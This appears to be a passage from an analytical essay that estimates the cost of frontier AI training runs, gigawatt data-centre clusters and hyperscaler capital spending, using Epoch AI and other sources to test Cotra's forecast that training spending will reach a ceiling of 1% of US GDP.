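Yearly spending figures also don't measure how long the purchases last. Fox points out that Americans still use some railway infrastructure from 1873 and fibre-optic cable from the 1990s, but finds it hard to imagine that AI chips from 2025 will be much use in ten years. Paul Kedrosky, an analyst quoted by Willison (2025), similarly objects to the railway comparison because data centres must replace hardware often to stay profitable.

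Suppose that AI equipment lasts five years and railway track lasts fifty. In Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, companies spend an average of about 2.4% of GDP a year on computing equipment. By the end of 2032, they would have retired everything they bought in the first three years, which accounts for about a quarter of the buildout's total spending. Maintaining the stock of equipment would then cost about 2.4% of GDP a year, although falling chip prices could make it cheaper to replace the same amount of computation. Replacing track worth 47% of GDP would cost only about 0.9% a year.

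AI chips have short lives, so a year of AI investment adds less to the country's lasting stock of capital than the same share of GDP spent on railways. Their short lives also mean that each training run uses up a larger part of their value. With steady spending, these two effects cancel for a training run. If chips lasted twice as long, companies would have twice as many in service, but a 100-day run would use up half as much of each chip's life.

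The amortised cost of running every chip in service for 100 days is therefore about 27% of one year's equipment spending, however long the chips last. If that spending is 2.4% of GDP, the cost is 0.66% of GDP, and the buildings and power supply might add another 0.1%. If investment rose to 5.2% of GDP by the end of the period, the equipment cost alone would be about 0.95%. A 100-day run would cost about as much as Cotra's ceiling only if one organisation used all the AI equipment in the country, near the height of what might be the largest investment boom in the country's history. A 200-day run would need half as much equipment to reach it.

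## Evidence from estimates of what the largest training runs cost

Cotra's ceiling applies to the cost of one final training run. Developers rarely publish that cost, but Epoch AI has estimated it for dozens of models. The highest published estimate is about $490 million, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. That was 0.0016% of US GDP, so the cost would have to grow more than 600-fold to reach the 1% ceiling.

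### How Epoch AI prices a run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* and apply it to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. They start with the purchase price of the AI chips, servers and networking equipment, work out how much value this equipment lost during the training run, and add the cost of electricity.

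In this method, equipment loses value because newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues assume that performance per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year on the market. For a run much shorter than a year, the formula is:

> amortised cost ≈ value of the equipment when the run starts × length of the run in years × 0.32

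The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the value is falling when the run begins, and it equals 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If the A100 had been on sale for two years when the run began, and the hardware lost value at a continuous rate of 32% a year, it was worth about $420 million by then. Over a 95-day run, or 0.26 years, it would have lost about another $35 million ($420 million × 0.26 × 0.32). Electricity brings the total close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues give. On average, they attribute 44% of a run's cost to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the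 network and 9% to electricity.

They also tried a simpler method, multiplying the hours of chip time by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. This gave costs about twice as high on average. They think it overstates what the largest developers pay, since those companies usually own their chips or negotiate private rental deals.

Cottier and colleagues consider individual estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and a factor of five for models trained on Google's own chips, which have no market price. GPT-4's run could therefore have cost between about $10 million and $160 million. Neither method includes data-centre buildings or the cost of acquiring training data.

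Cotra and Epoch AI also assume that hardware loses value at different rates. Cotra assumed that hardware lasts two years, so each year of training uses up half of its purchase price. In Epoch AI's formula, each year uses up 32% of the hardware's current value. For a run on new chips, Cotra's assumption would make the hardware cost about one and a half times as much.

### The costliest run of each year

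For 2023, the most expensive training run is GPT-4's, at $40 million. Google's Gemini Ultra used more computation but cost about $30 million, partly because Google designs its own chips and avoids Nvidia's markup.

The largest training run of 2024 was probably GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI seems to have carried out between May and September, before releasing the model in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about $390 million. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million. This estimate uses rental prices, which is reasonable because OpenAI owned very few chips. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the $40 million figure for GPT-4, which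 might have cost around $80 million at rental prices.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It calculated the cost of those hours from rental rates of about $2 per hour, and again from chip depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both ways. Both calculations use the same number of hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that figure. Epoch AI inferred the number of hours from what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, and from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

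No published cost estimate for 2026 is higher than the one for Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after inflation, a rise that Grok 4 alone accounts for. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026.

Someone had probably paid for a larger run by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the flat record may mostly reflect secrecy. There was also a real pause, which Transformer attributes partly to a chip shortage and partly to cheaper ways of improving models. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 GPUs. That was about half of OpenAI's computing capacity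 at the end of 2024 and about a ninth at the end of 2025.

Two rough calculations give a range for the cost of the largest training run in 2026. If the run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the cost per FLOP fell in line with chip prices after Grok 4, it cost about $0.7 billion. The higher figure is based on testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing this year. Anthropic's computing bill is running at close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If half of OpenAI's spending goes to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final runs, those runs cost about $2.4 billion together. A single run would cost less, unless OpenAI now puts a larger share of its research budget into final runs.

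| Year | Costliest run | Cost in that year's dollars | Cost in 2020 dollars | Cotra's schedule, 2020 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | $34 million | $63 million | 0.0001% |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $330 million | $250 million | 0.0013% |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $400 million | $1 billion | 0.0016% |
| 2026 | not known | $0.7–2.4 billion | $0.5–1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.002–0.007% |

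The schedule's figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated by assuming steady growth from AlphaStar's $1 million in 2020. Actual costs were well within the schedule's margin of error in both years, but fell below the schedule in 2025.

### Whether a run cost $1 billion in 2025

Grok 4's training run probably cost less than the $1 billion in Cotra's forecast, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the run in 2020 dollars. Spreading the cost of the chips over two years, as Cotra did, would raise the estimate to roughly $600 million, still short of $1 billion. An error of a factor of three in Epoch AI's estimate would close the gap, so a billion-dollar run is still possible.

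OpenAI's budget gives a second check. The company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About half went to research and development. If final training runs took a tenth of that half, they cost around $800 million in total, or $640 million in 2020 dollars. A single run would have cost more than $1 billion if it took a fifth of the research computing, though nothing suggests that one did.

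Some people in the industry expected such a run sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than half of that. Amodei may have counted costs that Epoch AI leaves out, or known of a run that Epoch AI didn't.

The largest training runs cost more than Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025. OpenAI also spent about $8 billion on research computing that year, excluding salaries, which is close to the $10 billion project that Rohin Shah doubted would happen by 2025. Only a small part of that $8 billion went into final training runs.

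### Whether training computation reached 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Cotra's model projected that a $1 billion training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, which xAI released in February of that year. Grok 4 followed within months at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these figures, the largest run used a quarter more computation than Cotra projected, at 40% of the cost.

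The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 may be somewhat high. Dividing it by 246 million chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, which is 57% of an H100's peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume that two Chinese companies reached 15–35% of peak in the main part of training, on chips with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 35%, Grok 4's chip-hours would yield only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed and would make the higher total more plausible.

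Either way, computation was cheaper than Cotra expected. Grok 4's training used about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar, three times the 4 × 10¹⁷ in Cotra's model, and even the lower total implies nearly twice Cotra's figure. AlphaStar's 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was probably a pessimistic starting point, and hardware then improved faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time for AI chip performance per dollar at 1.7 years since 2023, compared with the 2.5 years Cotra assumed.

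In 2025, cheaper computation roughly made up for lower spending, so the largest training runs used about as much computation as forecast. But the lower spending was further from the ceiling. A developer that needs only $400 million to buy the forecast computation has more room to increase its spending later.

### When the trend would reach 1% of GDP

Cotra's schedule has spending grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million would lead to a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are especially uncertain, raised the estimated growth to about threefold a year.

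Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that performance per dollar is improving 1.49-fold a year. Together these imply that training computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI finds since 2020. The newer cost trend covers only frontier language models, while the 2024 study also included other kinds of system and went back to 2016.

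The record cost has grown more slowly than that in recent years. It rose tenfold between March 2023 and July 2026, which is a factor of two a year. The rate is this low partly because no run since Grok 4 has set a new record, and a single disclosure could raise it substantially.

In 2025, 1% of GDP was $309 billion, or 630 times the cost of Grok 4. If costs grow by a factor *g* each year and the economy by 3%, the time until a run reaches the ceiling is:

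> years = ln 630 ÷ (ln *g* − ln 1.03)

With *g* at 3.5, the answer is 6.45 ÷ 1.22, or 5.3 years.

| Yearly growth in cost | Where the growth rate comes from | Saturation date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Cotra's schedule after 2025 | 2045 |
| 2.0 | Record cost from GPT-4 to July 2026 | late 2035 |
| 2.4 | Cottier and colleagues, 2016–2023 | late 2032 |
| 3.5, then 2.5 from 2027 | Current trend, with runs no longer getting longer | mid-2031 |
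| 3.5 | Current trend | 2030 |

The second row starts from 2026, and the others start from Grok 4's cost in 2025. The largest run is well behind Cotra's schedule today, but if its cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will catch up in 2026 and reach the ceiling in 2030, twelve years before her date of 2042. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of three, the 2030 date moves by less than a year.

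The fourth row allows for a limit on how long a run can usefully last. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. Costs would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

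If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $21 billion in 2028, $74 billion in 2029 and $257 billion in 2030. The 2029 run alone would cost more than OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing in 2026. The trend can't continue that long unless the whole industry's spending grows very quickly or a single run takes a much larger share of it.

### From the whole industry to one run

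Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go into service. With a six-month delay, the total would be about 12 million.

The five developers with the most computation are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence group and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's group are especially uncertain, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Those uses and smaller developers probably account for much of the remaining 62%.

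OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about 11% of the world's total. It used roughly half of its computation in 2025 for research and development, and the rest to run its products. Denain and Wu put the share of research computing that went to final runs at 9.6% for 2024. Multiplying the three gives:

> 11% × 50% × 9.6% ≈ 0.5%

So about $5 of every $1,000 worth of the world's AI computation went to final training runs at the developer with the most computation. The three percentages come from slightly different periods, and the last may have changed since 2024.

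Epoch AI expects the world's AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or 3% of US GDP. Half a percent of that spending is $5 billion, which is about 0.016% of US GDP and a sixtieth of Cotra's ceiling. This figure is probably too high for the cost of the runs, because companies are buying chips much faster than they are wearing them out.

Each of the three shares could rise. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computation and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

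If total AI spending rose to 5% of US GDP, the top of the range that Goldman Sachs gives for past investment peaks, a single training run would have to take a fifth of that spending to cost 1% of GDP. That is about 40 times the share that OpenAI's final training runs take now. A developer could reach a fifth if it had half of the world's AI computation, used 80% of that for research, and put half of its research computing into one run. That isn't impossible, but it is very far from OpenAI's current allocation.

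### What the final-run share implies for the fivefold ratio

The three companies that Denain and Wu studied provide the best recent evidence on Cotra's assumption that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run.

| Company | Research computing | Share for final runs | Research computing ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
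| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the cost of the models each company released over a similar period, shifted by one quarter because companies pay for computing before they release a model. They estimated the FLOP used for each model, calculated how many chip-hours that would take, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different chip efficiencies and prices.

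MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding them lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). This is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers for research computing, which leaves out any work on its own machines.

The OpenAI estimate has a different weakness. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Those documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total for training and research was $6 billion and the final-run share was 8%.

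OpenAI's ratio of about ten would halve the ceiling to 0.5% of GDP, or $162 billion in 2026. That ratio is at the top of the range Cotra expected for expensive projects.

Denain and Wu's ratio covers only computing, whereas Cotra's covers everything a project pays for. According to Epoch AI, for example, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on running its models. The remaining $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else. Adding it to the research computing raises the total by about 70%, and the same adjustment would raise OpenAI's ratio from 10 to about 18. The 18 is an upper figure, because some of the $2.9 billion must have gone to sales and administration.

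Accounting for timing, by contrast, lowers the ratio. A company's research in one year supports models it will train later, and final runs are quickly getting more expensive. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing other than final runs in 2024. If all of that was preparation for final runs costing $1.7 billion, 3.5 times as much as those in 2024, the ratio would be only 3.7. Denain and Wu's one-quarter shift corrects for a small part of this effect.

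GPT-4 is the best case for comparing a single project's total cost with the cost of its final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of its whole development at $90 million. In the four projects they studied, hardware made up 47–65% of the total cost and staff most of the rest, so GPT-4 probably cost $140–190 million in total. That is 3.5 to 4.8 times the $40 million for the final run, close to Cotra's ratio of five. But the $90 million relies on an assumption that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run. Cottier and colleagues based that range mainly on what was known about GPT-3 and two other older models, and didn't observe OpenAI's experiments.

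A national project might also spend differently from any of these companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a developer behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip many experiments. This could explain MiniMax's higher share, though Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern. A government trying to build something new would have nobody to copy. But it wouldn't have to release a stream of products, and a run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would give it a strong reason to economise on everything else.

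Ratios from 3.7 to 18 would put the ceiling between about 1.35% and 0.28% of GDP. Cotra's 1% is in the upper part of that range. Spending would take about five years to rise from the bottom of the range to the top on her schedule, or about 15 months if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year.

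## Evidence from the construction cost of gigawatt AI clusters

The training run for Grok 4 cost about $490 million, but the newest clusters (networked groups of AI chips that can work on one computation) cost tens of billions of dollars to build. A one-gigawatt cluster costs roughly $40 billion, or 0.12–0.13% of US GDP. A single site would need about eight gigawatts to cost 1% of GDP, and the largest one operating today has 1.2 gigawatts. Comparing a site's full cost with 1% of GDP also overstates spending on a training run, because a run uses up only a small part of that cost.

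### Why companies count in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough electricity for roughly a million American homes. In late 2025, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon described their companies' growth in gigawatts rather than servers or chips, and each reported adding at least one gigawatt. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) explains that power is now the scarcest resource. Grid connections and permits can take several years, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that in many places electricity limits a new site more than land or network links do.

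Power is also convenient for estimating price. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, even though each generation does far more computing. Epoch AI therefore applies one price per gigawatt to every site, regardless of its chips.

A cluster's size in gigawatts can refer to either *IT power*, which is what the computing hardware needs, or *total facility power*, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes total power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies like Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. A site with one gigawatt of total power may therefore have only about 0.7 gigawatts for its computers.

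An Nvidia GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 142 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of IT power can run about 7,000 racks, or roughly 500,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt provides as much computing as 1.2 million H100s at the largest sites with Nvidia chips, and as much as about 0.8 million H100s at Amazon's site for Anthropic. A developer with 1.2 million H100-equivalents could complete Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in less than nine days.

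### Two costings of a gigawatt

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion of that, and buildings, land and electrical works for the other $12 billion. Running the site costs another $0.9 billion a year. Electricity is about $0.6 billion of this, assuming the site uses 71% of its capacity on average and electricity costs 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

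Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly charge, covering wear and the cost of capital, so that it can be compared with the running costs. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networking, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The total cost of owning the site is $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of it. The total depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. It is about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

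Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a 200-megawatt campus costing $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Five such campuses would make a gigawatt and cost $41 billion.

The gap between the two results is larger than it looks, because Epoch AI counts only IT power in its gigawatt, while Van Nieuwerburgh counts total power. His 200-megawatt campus has only 167 megawatts for computing.

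| | Epoch AI | Van Nieuwerburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment, per GW of IT power | $26 billion | $34 billion |
| Buildings, land and power, per GW of IT power | $12 billion | $16 billion |
| Total, per GW of IT power | $38 billion | $49 billion |
| Total, per GW of total power | about $30 billion | $41 billion |

On the same basis, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is nearly 30% higher, and the gap is about the same for equipment as for buildings. He prices a slightly newer Nvidia rack, which may explain some of the difference in equipment. A recent deal is closer to his figure. Epoch AI reports that investors lent $34.5 billion, for computing equipment alone, to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease.

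A difference in units also explains the apparent fall in Epoch AI's own estimate, and the price itself probably hasn't fallen. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes networking and other computing hardware outside the servers. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so this is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

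### Why some estimates reach $50 billion

Banks and suppliers estimate that a gigawatt AI cluster costs between about $30 billion and nearly $60 billion. IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of $30.7 billion for a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, including $17.1 billion for chips and servers. ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026) gives a range equivalent to $49–57 billion.

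Much of the spread in estimates comes from assuming different generations of chips. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 racks, while Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing its figure on later, more expensive chips.

Those chips, called Vera Rubin, are now in production. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the manufacturer Foxconn's estimate of up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone. Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt has more racks, about 5,850, but they are older ones that cost $4 million each, or $23 billion in all.

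Memory chips account for a large part of the increase. Morgan Stanley priced the new rack at $7.8 million, while Bernstein put it at $9.1 million. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that Bernstein attributes the gap to out-of-date memory prices in Morgan Stanley's estimate. Across 3,557 racks, the difference is $4.6 billion per gigawatt.

Nvidia, which sells the most expensive part of a gigawatt cluster, expects the cost of building one to keep rising. A speaker at its 2026 keynote in Taipei said it would soon reach $80–100 billion (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*).

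| Estimate | Cost of one gigawatt | Share of 2026 US GDP | Gigawatts that cost 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $30.7 billion | 0.09% | 10.6 |
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | 0.12% | 8.6 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | 0.13% | 7.9 |
| Foxconn | $47 billion | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Bank of America, upper figure | $57 billion | 0.18% | 5.7 |
| Nvidia, upper forecast | $100 billion | 0.31% | 3.2 |

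Eight gigawatts is a reasonable central estimate for a site with today's equipment. If Nvidia's forecast is right, three or four gigawatts would be enough.

### How large the biggest sites are

Companies often announce a site's final size years before it can draw that much power. Epoch AI estimates both operating and planned capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. The operating figures below are from late November 2026. The planned figures come mostly from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the costs assume $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

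| Site | Operating IT power | Cost so far, share of 2026 GDP | Planned IT power | Cost when complete, share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX's xAI), Tennessee | 1.25 GW | $47 billion, 0.15% | 1.53 GW in 2027 | $58 billion, 0.18% |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), Indiana | 1.04 GW | $39 billion, 0.12% | 1.93 GW in 2028 | $73 billion, 0.23% |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), Texas | 0.82 GW | $31 billion, 0.10% | about 0.86 GW | $33 billion, 0.10% |
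| Hyperion (Meta), Louisiana | none expected before 2028 | – | 1.63 GW in 2028 | $62 billion, 0.19% |

The Abilene data center is nearly finished. Its developer planned 1.2 gigawatts of total power, or about 0.86 gigawatts for computing at Epoch AI's usual ratio. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the whole site costs $32 billion.

The other estimates are less certain. Epoch AI finds that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 might have cost anywhere from $34 billion to $66 billion. Colossus 2's estimated capacity also rose by 300 megawatts during November.

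Announced prices need even more care. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes Hyperion as a project of about two gigawatts and $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. That is close to what he and Epoch AI allow for buildings and power alone, so the announced price probably leaves out most of the chips. Hyperion is likely to cost about twice that price.

Construction dates also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected another Meta site, Prometheus, to pass one gigawatt of total power in May 2026. A year after that forecast, the site had 676 megawatts of IT power, or about 810 megawatts in total. The date for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI knows to be under construction, has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. The Fairwater site would cost about $86 billion, or 0.26% of GDP, at 2.26 gigawatts.

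That is still barely a quarter of the eight-gigawatt mark. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues from Colossus 2's present size, some site will pass 8.6 gigawatts of IT power in early 2029. But the same trend implies a site of more than four gigawatts by the time Fairwater opens, nearly twice Fairwater's planned size. Somebody could still start and finish a larger site by then, since the big sites have taken between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began.

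The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and a single site costing 1% of GDP would need more than half that much.

A company can reach 1% of GDP sooner by building at several sites. The seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme have more than nine gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At $30–41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost 0.8–1.1% of GDP. OpenAI might be able to spread one training run across them, but long-distance connections add more ways for a run to fail. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that developers would keep each run at a single site for the next two years.

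### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

Suppose that a developer pays $38 billion for a one-gigawatt cluster, writes it off evenly over five years, and uses all of it for a 100-day training run:

> $38 billion × 100 days ÷ 1,826 days ≈ $2.1 billion

The cluster's purchase price is 0.12% of US GDP in 2026, and the training run's share of that price is 0.006% of GDP. The cluster would last long enough for 18 such runs.

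Five years is a conventional assumption for the life of the equipment, and it matches Anthropic's lease on the Google chips. Buildings last longer, which lowers the yearly cost, but electricity, maintenance and the cost of capital roughly offset this. Epoch AI's yearly total of $8.5 billion works out to $2.3 billion for a 100-day run. With a three-year life for the equipment, the run would cost $3.6 billion, or 0.011% of GDP. Applying Cotra's two-year life to the entire $38 billion gives $5.2 billion, or 0.016% of GDP.

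Rental prices can give a much higher figure. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a gigawatt rents for about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months, and for between a quarter and just under half of that on contracts of five years or more. A 100-day run would cost a developer roughly $3–5 billion at the long-term rate and $11 billion at the short-term rate, which is more than a quarter of what the cluster cost to build. The short-term premium probably reflects the current scarcity of large clusters. Even at that rate, the run would cost 0.03% of GDP, about a thirtieth of Cotra's ceiling.

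In Cotra's 2020 forecast, willingness to spend covers only the final training run, which supports counting only that run's share of the cluster's price. The forecast's FLOP-per-dollar term also spreads a chip's price over all the computation it performs in its lifetime. Multiplying that term by the full $38 billion purchase price would therefore give the computation the cluster can do before it wears out, and attribute all of it to a 100-day run.

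If a government built a cluster for one AI project and had no other use for it, the full $38 billion purchase price would belong in the project's budget, which Cotra capped at 5% of GDP over five years. Today's large clusters have other uses. Epoch AI, for example, lists three users for Colossus 2: xAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic.

Confusing the cost of building a cluster with the cost of a training run on it greatly changes how accurate the forecast looks. A $38 billion cluster costs about $30 billion in 2020 dollars, a level that Cotra's schedule reaches for a single run in late 2034. A 100-day run on that cluster costs about $1.65 billion in the same dollars, which her schedule reaches in mid-2026. Such a run would use roughly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 12 times as much as Grok 4, if its chips worked as efficiently as Grok 4's.

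The eight-gigawatt threshold also applies only to the purchase price. If the cluster's cost is written off over five years, a developer would need about 156 gigawatts of IT power for a 100-day training run to use up 1% of GDP. A cluster that size would cost $5.9 trillion and have ten times the combined capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

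## Evidence from company accounts, 2023 to 2026

Large technology companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so their totals are much better known than the cost of any training run. The hyperscalers' combined capex passed 1% of US GDP in 2025 and will probably be about 2.4% in 2026. Amazon, the largest spender, accounts for about 0.7% of GDP.

### Combined spending

*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the investment company Vanguard, covers the years from 2020 onward. Its 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

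| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Growth on the year before | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – | 0.45% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | 0.55% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | 0.82% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | 1.35% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% | 2.39% |

Spending fell slightly in 2023 and then grew faster each year, reaching five times the 2023 level in 2026. 2025 was the first full year in which spending exceeded 1% of GDP. If spending rose steadily between 2024 and 2025, the annual rate passed 1% of GDP around the end of 2024.

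Vanguard doesn't name the companies in its total, but they are probably Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October guidance of the first four and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. Vanguard's total is $37–57 billion higher, which would fit a fifth, smaller spender such as Oracle, and Epoch AI includes Oracle in its own five-company count. Analysts' forecasts collected by Visible Alpha, a data service, are also close to Vanguard's figures, at $404 billion for 2025 and $790 billion for 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

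The research firm TrendForce has a broader total of $957 billion for 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The total covers nine companies: the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce puts growth from 2025 at 106%, so its 2025 total was about $465 billion.

TrendForce's total is harder to reconcile with Vanguard's series. If Vanguard counts the five American companies, subtracting its figures from TrendForce's leaves $49 billion for the four Chinese ones in 2025 and $180 billion in 2026. Their spending seems unlikely to nearly quadruple in a year. TrendForce probably also has higher figures for the American companies, perhaps because it includes more of their leases or expects them to exceed their guidance. The five-company total is better to compare with US GDP in any case.

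Leases also cause smaller differences. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion, including finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). 鲍 (2026), in *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter, apparently excluding them.

### Spending by company in 2026

Most of the large spenders raised their planned capital expenditure during the year. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate, and the other figures are the companies' own guidance.

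| Company | Capex, third quarter | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | October guidance, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | 0.68% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.60–0.63% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.42–0.45% |
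| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% |

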